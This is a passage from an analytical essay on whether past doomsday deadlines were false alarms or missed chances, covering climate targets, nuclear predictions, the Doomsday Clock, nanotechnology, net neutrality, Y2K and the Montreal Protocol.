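7. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. Two years later the former US secretary of state John Kerry said nine years were left to avert the worst consequences.

The year 2030 appears in step 4 as the early end of a range for reaching 1.5°C if nothing changes, and in step 5 as a milestone in a plan for avoiding 1.5°C. Readers who combined the two got a single date by which the world had to act or suffer catastrophe. This left out the later 22 years of the range and the condition that all this applied to people who wanted to stay within 1.5°C. The IPCC had not identified 1.5°C as the point where catastrophe begins.

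The conversion into time also hides an assumption. If B is the remaining carbon budget and E is annual emissions, the time left is

T = B / E

but only while E stays the same. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives the current figures for 1.5°C as 150 billion tonnes of budget and 43.3 billion tonnes of emissions a year, so T is about 3.5 years. Suppose instead that emissions fell in a straight line to zero over N years. The total would be E × N / 2, and the budget would last until N = 2B / E, or about 7 years, by which time nobody would be emitting anything. (A cut that fast is not a realistic prospect.) As Asayama and colleagues put it, cuts slow the countdown, net zero stops it, and removing carbon dioxide from the air turns it back. A countdown clock displays a date that depends on what people do next as though it were fixed.

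Several climate scientists objected at the time, but the phrase spread from activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion to the World Economic Forum and UNEP itself. Pearce and Lindemer, in *Communications*, report that the IPCC issued no official clarification. It had spent years building its authority as a defence against people who denied the science, but this misreading came from people who wanted faster action.

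The 12-year deadline, 2030, has not yet passed, and it may prove roughly right for when warming crosses 1.5°C. The world averaged 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels in 2024 and 1.43°C in 2025, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures listed by Jeong (2026) for the Korean site iNews24. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47°C for January to September 2026, with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, still building. Pan (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the EU's Copernicus service put the chance of 2026 as a whole exceeding 1.5°C at more than 99%. Single years do not establish that the threshold has been crossed, since the IPCC now uses 20-year averages, but the crossing looks likely to come near the early end of the range given in 2018. If it does, the slogan will have been about right on the timing but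 wrong about the consequences.

### Now or never, for 1.5°C

The IPCC itself used the language of ultimatums in April 2022, when Jim Skea, who co-chaired its working group on cutting emissions, said it was "now or never" for limiting warming to 1.5°C (IPCC, *The evidence is clear*, 2022). This claim was better than the 2018 slogan because it named the outcome at stake and the IPCC attached conditions that anybody could check. In the scenarios it had assessed, global greenhouse gas emissions had to peak before 2025 at the latest and fall by 43% by 2030, with methane down by about a third. Even then, the IPCC thought it "almost inevitable" that warming would temporarily exceed 1.5°C, though it could return below that level by the end of the century.

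The world has not met those conditions. UNEP found emissions in 2025 "comparable" to those in 2024. They fell by about 0.16 billion tonnes, which is far too small a drop to show a change of direction given the uncertainty in the figures. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict has cut oil use. But it expects total carbon dioxide emissions to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes because of fires and forest loss. One of its researchers, Glen Peters, warned that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change is behind it. Even if countries carried out their new pledges in full, emissions in 2030 would be only 5–8% below the 2025 level.

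In October 2026 UNEP concluded that the chance of holding warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot "has been lost", and that larger exceedance is "imminent and unavoidable". Skea's deadline was therefore real in its own terms, since that limit could have been met under stated conditions, governments did not meet those conditions, and the limit can no longer be met.

Another deadline in the same press release has held up less well. The IPCC wrote that limiting warming to around 2°C "still requires" emissions to peak before 2025. Emissions had not clearly peaked by 2026, yet UNEP still describes pathways below 2°C. The 2025 date probably depended a lot on how modellers built their scenarios. UNEP notes, for instance, that its own previous 1.5°C scenario assumed cuts beginning in 2020. Once that year has passed, modellers can build a new scenario that starts later, and the 2°C limit still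 left room for that.

Hulme would say that it was too late to meet the 1.5°C goal long before Skea's "now or never" statement in 2022. In an interview with Grist (2025), he called the goal "99 percent impossible to achieve" even when governments adopted it, and said that everybody who understood the climate and the world's energy system knew this. But he mostly means that the energy system could not be changed fast enough, whereas the IPCC was describing which emission paths would be sufficient, without promising that governments would choose one. People deciding where to put their effort need to know both what would be sufficient and whether it is achievable, and the 2022 statement covered only the first.

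### What officials say now

UNEP has replaced the lost target with a "lowest possible" overshoot, in which warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and have about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. This requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 45% below 2025 levels by 2035 and removing much more carbon dioxide from the air. Current pledges, if carried out, would cut emissions by 11–15%.

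The new benchmark makes the task look smaller. The 2035 gap between countries' pledges and the required emissions is 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion under the old 1.5°C scenario. Asayama and colleagues had written in 2019 that policymakers facing a tight deadline might extend it by allowing a temporary overshoot, which would let them avoid appearing to fail. UNEP said openly that the original chance was gone and explained why, which Prince Charles does not seem to have done, and it published the old gap alongside the new. But it still moved the deadline, and the next one depends on carbon removal that barely exists. According to the Global Carbon Project, novel removal methods offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions per year.

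The UN has not settled on one message. Its information centre for western Europe put "no longer viable" in its headline about the 1.5°C goal (UNRIC's *Climate* (2026)) on the same day that UNEP wrote that countries could still keep the Paris goals within reach. Guterres told the November conference that overshoot was inevitable, but also that "the clock is winding down". He said emissions reached all-time highs in 2025, which is true of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels but not, on UNEP's provisional figures, of greenhouse gases as a whole. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national policies, has introduced a further threshold by warning that the overshoot itself could become permanent, as reported in Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026).

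A sceptic would be partly right to see the familiar pattern here, in which a new last chance replaces the old one. But the warning about permanent overshoot follows from the physics. The more carbon dioxide people emit above the budget, the more they must later remove to bring the temperature down, and at some point nobody will be able to remove enough. Setting a precise date for that point would make the warning a poor deadline, because the date depends on technology that hardly anyone has tried at scale.

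### False deadlines and missed ones

A deadline is false if the threshold never existed, or if acting after it works about as well as acting before it would have. It is missed if the threshold was real and people failed to act in time. People can also meet a real deadline, as governments arguably did with the ozone layer. On present evidence, the hundred-month clock was false. The 2022 deadline for 1.5°C was real, and the world missed it. Just after they pass, false and missed deadlines both look like warnings that came to nothing, so counting expired dates cannot distinguish them.

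A missed deadline also doesn't have to bring disaster. UNEP wrote that passing 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk", and that the danger grows with each further fraction of a degree and each further year. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's estimate that every five years of emissions at current levels raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. At that rate, another half a degree would take about 25 years.

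In the urgency formula, r is the share of an action's value that survives the deadline. It is close to zero for the goal of never exceeding 1.5°C and high for the broader goal of limiting damage. An advocate can be right to say "never" about the 1.5°C goal, but a listener who thinks the claim is about limiting damage will be badly misled. Cutting emissions in 2027 will still prevent a good deal of harm, though not the additional harm that cutting them in 2022 could have prevented.

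The climate may, however, contain real thresholds. UNEP lists ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral systems among the things that could change irreversibly. Experts have become more worried about these over time. The IPCC's 2001 assessment rated the risk of large, singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, as "high" only from about 5.5°C of warming. By 2018, as Asayama recounts, the IPCC had lowered that temperature to below 2°C. But nobody knows exactly where each threshold lies, and they are not all at 1.5°C. Each increase in warming therefore adds some chance of crossing one, so the expected harm rises gradually. This is a reason for urgency at every temperature, including those beyond the targets already missed.

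### The argument over deadline-ism

Hulme calls the practice of setting such dates "deadline-ism", and he objects to it even when the science behind the date is sound. He thinks people who set deadlines claim to know more about the future than anybody does. He also thinks they base the case for action on a prediction about a particular day, when it should rest on care and duty. Once the day passes, people may conclude that it is too late to act. "It is never too late to make purposeful interventions," he wrote when the hundred months ran out.

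That is true of climate policy as a whole, but it can be too late to save a particular reef. If campaigners stopped mentioning dates altogether, people would miss some accurate information about which losses are still avoidable.

Asayama and colleagues, including Hulme, made the fuller case in 2019. Besides the temptation to extend the deadline through overshoot, they worried about solar geoengineering, the reflection of some sunlight away from the Earth. It could hold temperatures down quickly and appear to meet the deadline without any cut in emissions. They described this as borrowing time, because people would still have to remove carbon dioxide on a large scale later. They also feared that politicians would use declarations of climate emergency, such as the one Britain's parliament had just made, to justify more authoritarian government. India's sterilisation campaign shows that this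 fear is reasonable in principle, though they gave no example of a government using a climate deadline in this way. Finally, they expected people to become cynical if disaster didn't arrive by the deadline, a prediction that experiments could test.

Asayama later added a psychological argument, borrowed from research on scarcity by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir. People who are short of time concentrate better on the task in front of them and neglect everything else. In climate policy, they might neglect fairness. Asayama's example is a very poor country that wants to extract its fossil fuels to meet basic needs. Under a strict carbon budget, it should leave them in the ground if they are inefficient to produce, and the question of who deserves the remaining emissions hardly comes up. Asayama concedes that the added concentration is a real benefit but does not measure whether it outweighs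 the neglect.

The economist Gernot Wagner and the engineer Constantine Samaras defended the 12-year deadline, but not the idea that catastrophe would follow it. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, a *New York Times* article of September 2019, they called the deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right". They said it was wrong because it was much too precise and because the world will not end in 2030. They quoted the NASA scientist Kate Marvel's description of climate change as a slope rather than a cliff, and agreed that it will never be too late to reduce emissions.

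Wagner and Samaras thought a deadline ten to twelve years away was right because equipment lasts a long time. Some American coal plants from the 1950s were still generating electricity when they wrote, and a car sold in 2020 could be on the road in 2040. A country can use these lifetimes to set a date without any claim about disaster. If it wants no petrol cars on its roads by 2050, and cars last about 20 years, dealers have to sell the last one around 2030. The deadline is soft, because the country could miss it and scrap cars early, though that would cost money. But it rests on facts anybody can look up. Wagner and Samaras added that ten to twelve years is near enough to hold people's attention and long enough for deep changes to take effect. That is an argument about the usefulness of the timeframe, and it would apply equally well in 2029.

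The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hulme told Grist that he did not object to the UN's development goals, which have a target date of 2030, because nobody says the chance to reduce poverty will vanish if the world misses it. Reynolds, who thinks alarmist deadlines do harm, could show how far the world had fallen short of the 2017 appeal only because Figueres and her co-authors had given dates and quantities. Where they had asked for "commitments" or "plans" with no date, he found little to check. Dates are therefore useful as targets because they let people check whether governments have met them, which is also why governments find them uncomfortable.

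People still disagree about whether a date can reach the public as a target rather than a point of no return. The 12-year deadline is a discouraging example, since its conditions were already missing from the first headline. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to correct such readings in public, even if that made it look political. Three years later, Skea put the condition in the same sentence as the ultimatum, which is probably as much as a speaker can do, but "now or never" is still the part short enough for a headline.

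## What became of the deadlines set for dangerous technologies?

In December 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, told a meeting of American researchers that unless governments restricted nuclear weapons, starting with an agreement to stop testing them, some of the bombs would explode within a decade at most. He called this a "certainty". The political scientist John Mueller collected this and many similar predictions in *Simplicity and Spook* (2005).

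Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Snow's prediction applied only if nuclear arms were not restricted. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They went on testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. If the 1963 treaty counts as the restriction Snow wanted, his prediction was never tested. But it hardly counts, since he had described a test agreement as only a token beginning, so the prediction was most likely wrong. Mueller left out the condition when he quoted Snow again in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), which makes the failure look clearer than it was.

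Snow had also recently set out the rule that this warning broke. In an address to a medical symposium, Snow (1960, *Honorary Degree Assembly*) told scientists to give upper and lower limits for a danger and to admit that they were guessing in between. He said that anyone who departed from strict honesty, "even to warn people", would do more harm than good in the long run.

Other dated nuclear predictions had escape clauses too. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would hold all the major weapons. None of these happened. The strategist Herman Kahn doubted in 1960 that the world would reach 2000, or perhaps even 1965, without a cataclysm unless people gave strategy "more serious and sober thought". Nobody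 can say whether people met that condition. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, so his prediction set no deadline for action.

Forecasts of how far the weapons would spread are easier to check. John F. Kennedy said during the 1960 presidential campaign that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by the next election. In late 1964 there were five, including China, which had tested its first bomb that October. Snow expected "China and several other states" to have stocks within six years and was right only about China. Even in 2025 there were only nine nuclear-armed states (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*).

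### What 81 quiet years are worth

Mueller concluded in 2018 that either people are "the luckiest people in history" or they have overstated the risks. But many levels of risk fall between these extremes. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years from 1946 to 2026 would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%, slightly less than the chance of correctly calling a coin toss. At 2% a year the chance falls to about 20%, and at 5% to under 2%.

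The years without nuclear war are therefore strong evidence against Snow's prediction. One way to read "certainty" is as a 99% chance of war within ten years. That means a chance of about 37% each year, which would make even one decade without war very surprising. Those years are weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year, which would still mean about a 40% chance of nuclear war over the next half century.

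The researcher Anders Sandberg estimated in The Conversation's *Doomsday clock moves closer to midnight* (2015) that 70 years without nuclear war implied an annual risk of 1.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 5.1%. These figures match a calculation that starts by treating every possible annual risk as equally likely. After n years without nuclear war, the average estimate is then 1/(n + 2), which is 1/72 for 70 years. After 81 years, it drops to 1.2%, and the interval becomes roughly 0.03% to 4.4%, with the top more than a hundred times the bottom. Sandberg warned that such a figure looks far more exact than it is, partly because the real risk changes from year to year.

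The record also includes near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had four submarines in the Atlantic whose crews could launch a nuclear attack without further orders, according to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), though accounts differ on how much authority the captains had. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to declassified records at the National Security Archive. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command aircraft took off (Kimball, 2019). According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system. After more false warnings the next spring, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he considered the situation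 "very serious".

The British think tank Chatham House collected cases of nuclear near-misses in a 2014 report, *Too Close for Comfort*, and the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses* puts the total at at least 13 since 1962. If each had carried an even chance of a nuclear detonation, the odds against avoiding one all 13 times would be about 8,000 to 1, so most of them cannot have been that close. With a one in ten chance each, the world would have avoided a detonation in all 13 about a quarter of the time, and 13 cases in 52 years would mean a risk of 2.5% a year.

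Mueller thinks a third world war was never close, and the incidents partly support his view, because in each one somebody or something stopped the escalation. In 1979, officers checked the radars and satellites themselves and found no missiles. But a check that worked 13 times might still fail one time in ten. Nobody knows the true failure rate, and nobody can work it out from the fact that no war happened.

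### The Doomsday Clock

Sceptics often treat the Doomsday Clock as the longest-running failed prediction. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by veterans of the American atomic bomb project, has published the clock since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the magazine's Science and Security Board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they had ever been. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists several reasons, including three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers and the coming expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* still gave 85 seconds in October 2026.

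Scoring a forecast requires an event, a deadline and preferably a probability. The Clock specifies none of these. Nobody has defined how much risk a minute represents, and since 2007 the board has also considered climate change, which has no single moment that would obviously count as midnight. The magazine's answers to readers' questions, which TRANSCEND reposted, describe the Clock as "not a forecasting tool". Sandberg called it a measure of the "strong feeling of urgency" among the people who set it.

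The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets its Doomsday Clock by discussion. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the original seven minutes to midnight partly because it looked good on the magazine's cover. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided on changes until his death in 1973, and a board of 18 experts now meets twice a year to discuss them. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the magazine's Board of Sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2022).

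The direction of a change in the Doomsday Clock shows whether the board is more worried than before, but it is a poor guide to short crises. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* points out that the hand didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight, and the next change, in 1963, moved it back to twelve minutes.

The Doomsday Clock is an open-ended warning presented as a countdown, so 79 years without midnight do not refute it. Nor does the 2026 setting add any evidence that a catastrophe is near beyond the reasons the board gives for it. With so little time left on the Clock, the board can keep signalling alarm only by moving the hand in ever smaller steps. In *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (404 Media, 2026), Joseph Cirincione, who has worked on arms control for decades, defends the Clock as a symbol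 but says that so near midnight "you're afraid the metric loses its power".

### The assemblers that did not arrive

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined assemblers, microscopic machines that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. Some might also copy themselves. In the worst case, runaway copies would consume living things for raw material, which Drexler called "gray goo".

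The dates came later. In 1995 Drexler estimated that the first assembler would arrive around 2015, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent voice on AI risk, guessed 2010 at the latest. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* in April 2000 that the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics, and warned that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group founded in 2002, considered molecular manufacturing almost certain by 2025.

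All of those dates have passed, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued from 2001 that nobody could, because the machine's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that the design did not need such fingers, and the two never agreed. The products that companies built under the name of nanotechnology were mostly materials and very small structures, such as particles for sunscreen, transistors a few nanometres thick in places, and the fatty capsules that carry the genetic material in some COVID-19 vaccines. Chemists have also made molecules that work as simple motors, but they have not made anything close to a factory.

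In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center, withdrew much of the original warning. They argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators, and that nobody would make one by accident. They still worried about deliberate misuse. They had corrected the mechanism, which was more informative than setting a new date would have been. The failed dates show that people who expected the technology were too optimistic about the engineering. They are little evidence of whether an assembler would be dangerous, since nobody has one to test.

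### The end of the internet

The deadline in one technology campaign was a vote on 14 December 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission was due to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular sites and from charging for faster delivery. CNN's headline on the repeal was "End of the internet as we know it". Two months later, Senate Democrats wrote that without the rules people would get the internet "one word at a time".

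The repeal took effect in June 2018. American providers did not begin selling access site by site, and connection speeds kept rising. The campaigners' milder fears had more support. Researchers led by David Choffnes at Northeastern University found in 2019 that most large American mobile carriers were slowing video, often when their networks were not busy. Some of the slowing had begun before the repeal, so the repeal cannot have caused all of it.

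The comparison is imperfect because the country never went entirely without rules. California passed a law in 2018, and an appeals court ruled the next year that the FCC could not forbid all such state laws. When California began enforcing its law in 2021, AT&T stopped exempting favoured video services from customers' data limits nationwide. Providers may also have behaved well because they expected the federal rules to return. Still, the prediction of a ruined internet was wrong, since nothing like that happened even between 2018 and 2021, when most Americans had no such protection.

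The claim that the repeal would be permanent was also wrong. The FCC restored the net neutrality rules in April 2024, more than six years after it voted to repeal them, though a federal court struck them down in January 2025. The campaign did have one real deadline, which got less attention than the FCC's vote. Until its session ended, Congress could cancel the repeal by simple majority under a special procedure. The Senate voted to do so in May 2018, but the House did not act in time.

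### Trains, electricity and a particle collider

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a *New York Times* conference that people had once expected all sorts of inventions, "from trains to electricity", to end the world. The claim is common, but it is hardly true of trains or electricity.

Victorian doctors and newspapers worried that the noise and shaking of trains could drive passengers violently insane. Surgeons also described "railway spine", a set of lasting complaints that followed collisions. According to a popular story, a Bavarian medical board warned in the 1830s that speed would cause delirium, but historians have not found the document. All these fears concerned passengers and bystanders. Some American Adventists came closest to Guo's claim. They read the railway as a biblical sign that the last days had come, but they did not think trains would bring them about.

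Fears about electricity were mostly about being electrocuted, and some were well founded. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street in front of a crowd, and the city soon began cutting down dangerous lines. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned against his rivals' alternating current and supported experiments that killed dogs and horses with it. He had a commercial motive, but the danger he warned about was household wiring.

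The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva fits the saying better. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on it. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, though hardly any physicists shared that fear. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, answered that cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years. Because black holes from cosmic rays could pass straight through the planet while slower ones from a collider might stay, the physicists also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones and still exist. The court dismissed the case, and the collider has been running, with pauses, since 2009.

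Nuclear weapons are the case where experts themselves took seriously the possibility that the world could end. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated well before the first test in 1945 that it could not. Snow, Russell and many others then feared what governments would do with weapons that worked. This history gives little support to the idea that experts raise such alarms over every invention.

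### The complete claims

Most of these warnings lack at least one part of a now-or-never claim. The Clock, Morgenthau's prophecy and the fears about trains and electricity have no date, and Kennedy's estimate was a forecast without an ultimatum. The year 2000 computer problem had a firm date and a known repair, but people carried out the repair, so it needs separate treatment. Six warnings remain after these exclusions.

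| Claim | Date | Remedy | Why later would be too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1951 | 2000 | One world government | Extinction or collapse would prevent it |
| Snow, 1960 | About 1970 | Restrict nuclear weapons | No reason: governments could still do it after a few explosions |
| Kahn, 1960 | 2000, perhaps 1965 | "Sober thought" | Too vague to judge |
| Joy, 2000 | About 2020 for assemblers | Give up the research | Self-copying machines might escape control |
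| Net neutrality, 2017 | 14 December 2017 | Keep the rules | No reason: the FCC could restore them, and did |
| Collider lawsuit, 2008 | First collisions | A court order | Nobody could remove the black hole |

Only Russell, Joy and the two plaintiffs made complete now-or-never claims. The plaintiffs' claim about the collider was false. Russell's deadline passed without world government or collapse, and Joy's passed without an assembler, but Joy's warning also covered genetics and robotics, and that part remains open. Three claims are too few to estimate a failure rate for this kind of warning, and a sceptic who cites a long history of technological ultimatums is mostly counting other kinds of fears.

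## When no disaster came, was the alarm false or was the disaster prevented?

A predicted disaster may fail to arrive by its deadline for several reasons. The warning may have been a false alarm, with no harm on its way. People may have heeded the warning and prevented the harm. Or something unrelated to the warning may have prevented it, as higher crop yields did for some of the predicted famines. Counts of expired dates, such as Rode and Fischbeck's, therefore overstate the number of false alarms if heeding any of the warnings prevented a disaster.

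Campaigners can make the opposite mistake by taking credit whenever a disaster doesn't happen. No outcome could then show they were wrong, because they would say their warning was right if disaster struck and their campaign had worked if it didn't.

Some arithmetic shows where better evidence might be. Let q be the probability, judged before the date, that a threat is real, and let s be the probability that nothing bad happens even if it is. A threat that isn't real always ends quietly. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the threat was real is

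q′ = qs / (qs + 1 − q)

Suppose there was a 50% chance that the threat was real (all the numbers here are invented). If everybody made repairs that work nine times in ten, the absence of a disaster lowers that chance only to 47%, so it is almost no evidence that the alarm was false. If nobody did anything, and a real threat would have passed harmlessly only one time in ten, the chance falls to 9%. A quiet outcome is therefore most informative when people ignored the warning.

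### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. A program that stored the year 2000 as "00" could read it as 1900 and get ages, expiry dates and interest payments wrong. Nobody could postpone the deadline, but Australia's Treasury pointed out beforehand that the known date gave firms time to plan around failures, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

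The date was certain, but whether repairs after it would be too late was much less so, since people routinely fix software after it fails. The predictions of disaster relied on many systems failing at once and bringing down others, and on the difficulty of reprogramming embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment.

American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, but Martyn Thomas concedes in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that they are not well supported. Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem and regards the repairs as a major success.

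His best evidence is the faults that engineers found. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have been inoperable. About a tenth of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. In a test in mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. However, designers usually make critical equipment stop safely when its computers fail, so the fault might have reduced Sweden's electricity supply without endangering anyone.

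The same testing showed that fears about embedded chips were greatly exaggerated. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had trouble with the year 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. The Senate committee reported that by the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. By then, organisations had already spent most of the money.

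### The countries and firms that did little

The economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that the danger from the Y2K bug was overstated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he accepted that the repair work had prevented some minor problems but concluded that most of the money was wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired their few critical systems in advance and used "fix on failure" for the rest, repairing them only if they broke.

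Quiggin's main evidence came from Italy and small businesses. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. That November Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. This advice amounted to a prediction about what would happen to people who had not prepared, and it was wrong. American officials had also worried about many of their country's 23 million small firms, but few of those firms reported any trouble.

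The security engineer Ross Anderson reached a similar view three weeks before 1 January 2000, so he was not judging in hindsight. In July 1998 he told colleagues at Cambridge University that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption and a 20% chance of no measurable damage. The university's departments then listed and checked their equipment. Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the bugs they found would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January. The university replaced two electronic door systems, for example, but somebody could have fitted an ordinary lock in half an hour.

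The engineers answer that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. Thomas points out that by the time the late starters needed them, suppliers had corrected their products and automatic tools had cut the cost of repair from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. At Cambridge, for example, the most expensive affected equipment, such as magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without patches from the manufacturers. Many organisations abroad set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

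Italy had also done more than its reputation suggests. In 1999 it spent $97 per telephone line and the United States spent $195, according to International Y2K Cooperation Center figures quoted by Thomas. The gap in total spending was probably wider because the Americans had started earlier, but Italy was still a partly treated case. If the help it received raised s from 0.1 to 0.6, its quiet new year would lower q only from 0.5 to about 0.38.

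Help from suppliers doesn't justify everything that organisations spent, though. A small firm protected by a free patch did not also need to pay a consultant. Quiggin also had an argument that does not depend on Italy. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to come during 1999, when many organisations' accounting systems entered the 2000 financial year. No critical system reportedly failed that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is a little too confident, because even if an average of three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there was about a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would then have been between five and six. But the argument counts strongly against a general collapse.

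Failures did happen after the date. A mistake in the repair itself left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the most serious British case, a laboratory program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in nine hospitals from January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some learned too late that they had been at high risk. The error was discovered only because a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies. Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it works when the failure is obvious, such as a door that won't open, but it is a bad policy for a program that gives plausible wrong answers.

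Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anybody had changed their mind. Yet when programmers objected in the comments, he agreed that fixing systems such as satellite navigation had been important. The two sides were mostly thinking of different systems. Engineers prevented real failures in large, date-dependent systems, though probably nothing close to the end of civilisation. The warnings about embedded chips and small firms were mostly false alarms.

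The Senate committee defended the spending by arguing that the risks had looked too serious in 1998 to justify doing less. That argument could be right even if the threat was small, because it is about whether people decided sensibly. Someone who accepted Anderson's 5% would have been foolish to do nothing. But the committee was also judging a campaign it had helped to lead.

### The ozone layer

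Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in a cycle:

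Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The cycle turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The early models predicted a gradual loss over many decades, but large losses came sooner. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. The models had missed reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which release chlorine in the polar spring. In August and September 1987, researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole and found that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle, rose steeply where ozone dropped. This direct test of the mechanism made natural explanations very hard to defend.

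Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, before scientists had finished analysing those flights. The treaty required rich countries only to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would have let chlorine keep accumulating. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened to the ozone layer if CFC production had grown by 3% a year without any controls. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed almost completely. By 2060 summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

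The later figures assume that people would have kept increasing production for decades while the damage grew, which seems unlikely. They measure the harm from never acting, which is greater than the harm from acting late. A 2015 study by Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and colleagues avoids most of this problem by stopping close to the present, so its less dramatic estimates are much harder to dispute. They calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

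A breach of the treaty also provided a small test of whether it worked. In 2018 scientists reported that the concentration of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been falling more slowly than expected since 2012, and they later traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China. Emissions dropped again after the discovery. The slower decline during the breach is what would be expected if the treaty was causing the decline.

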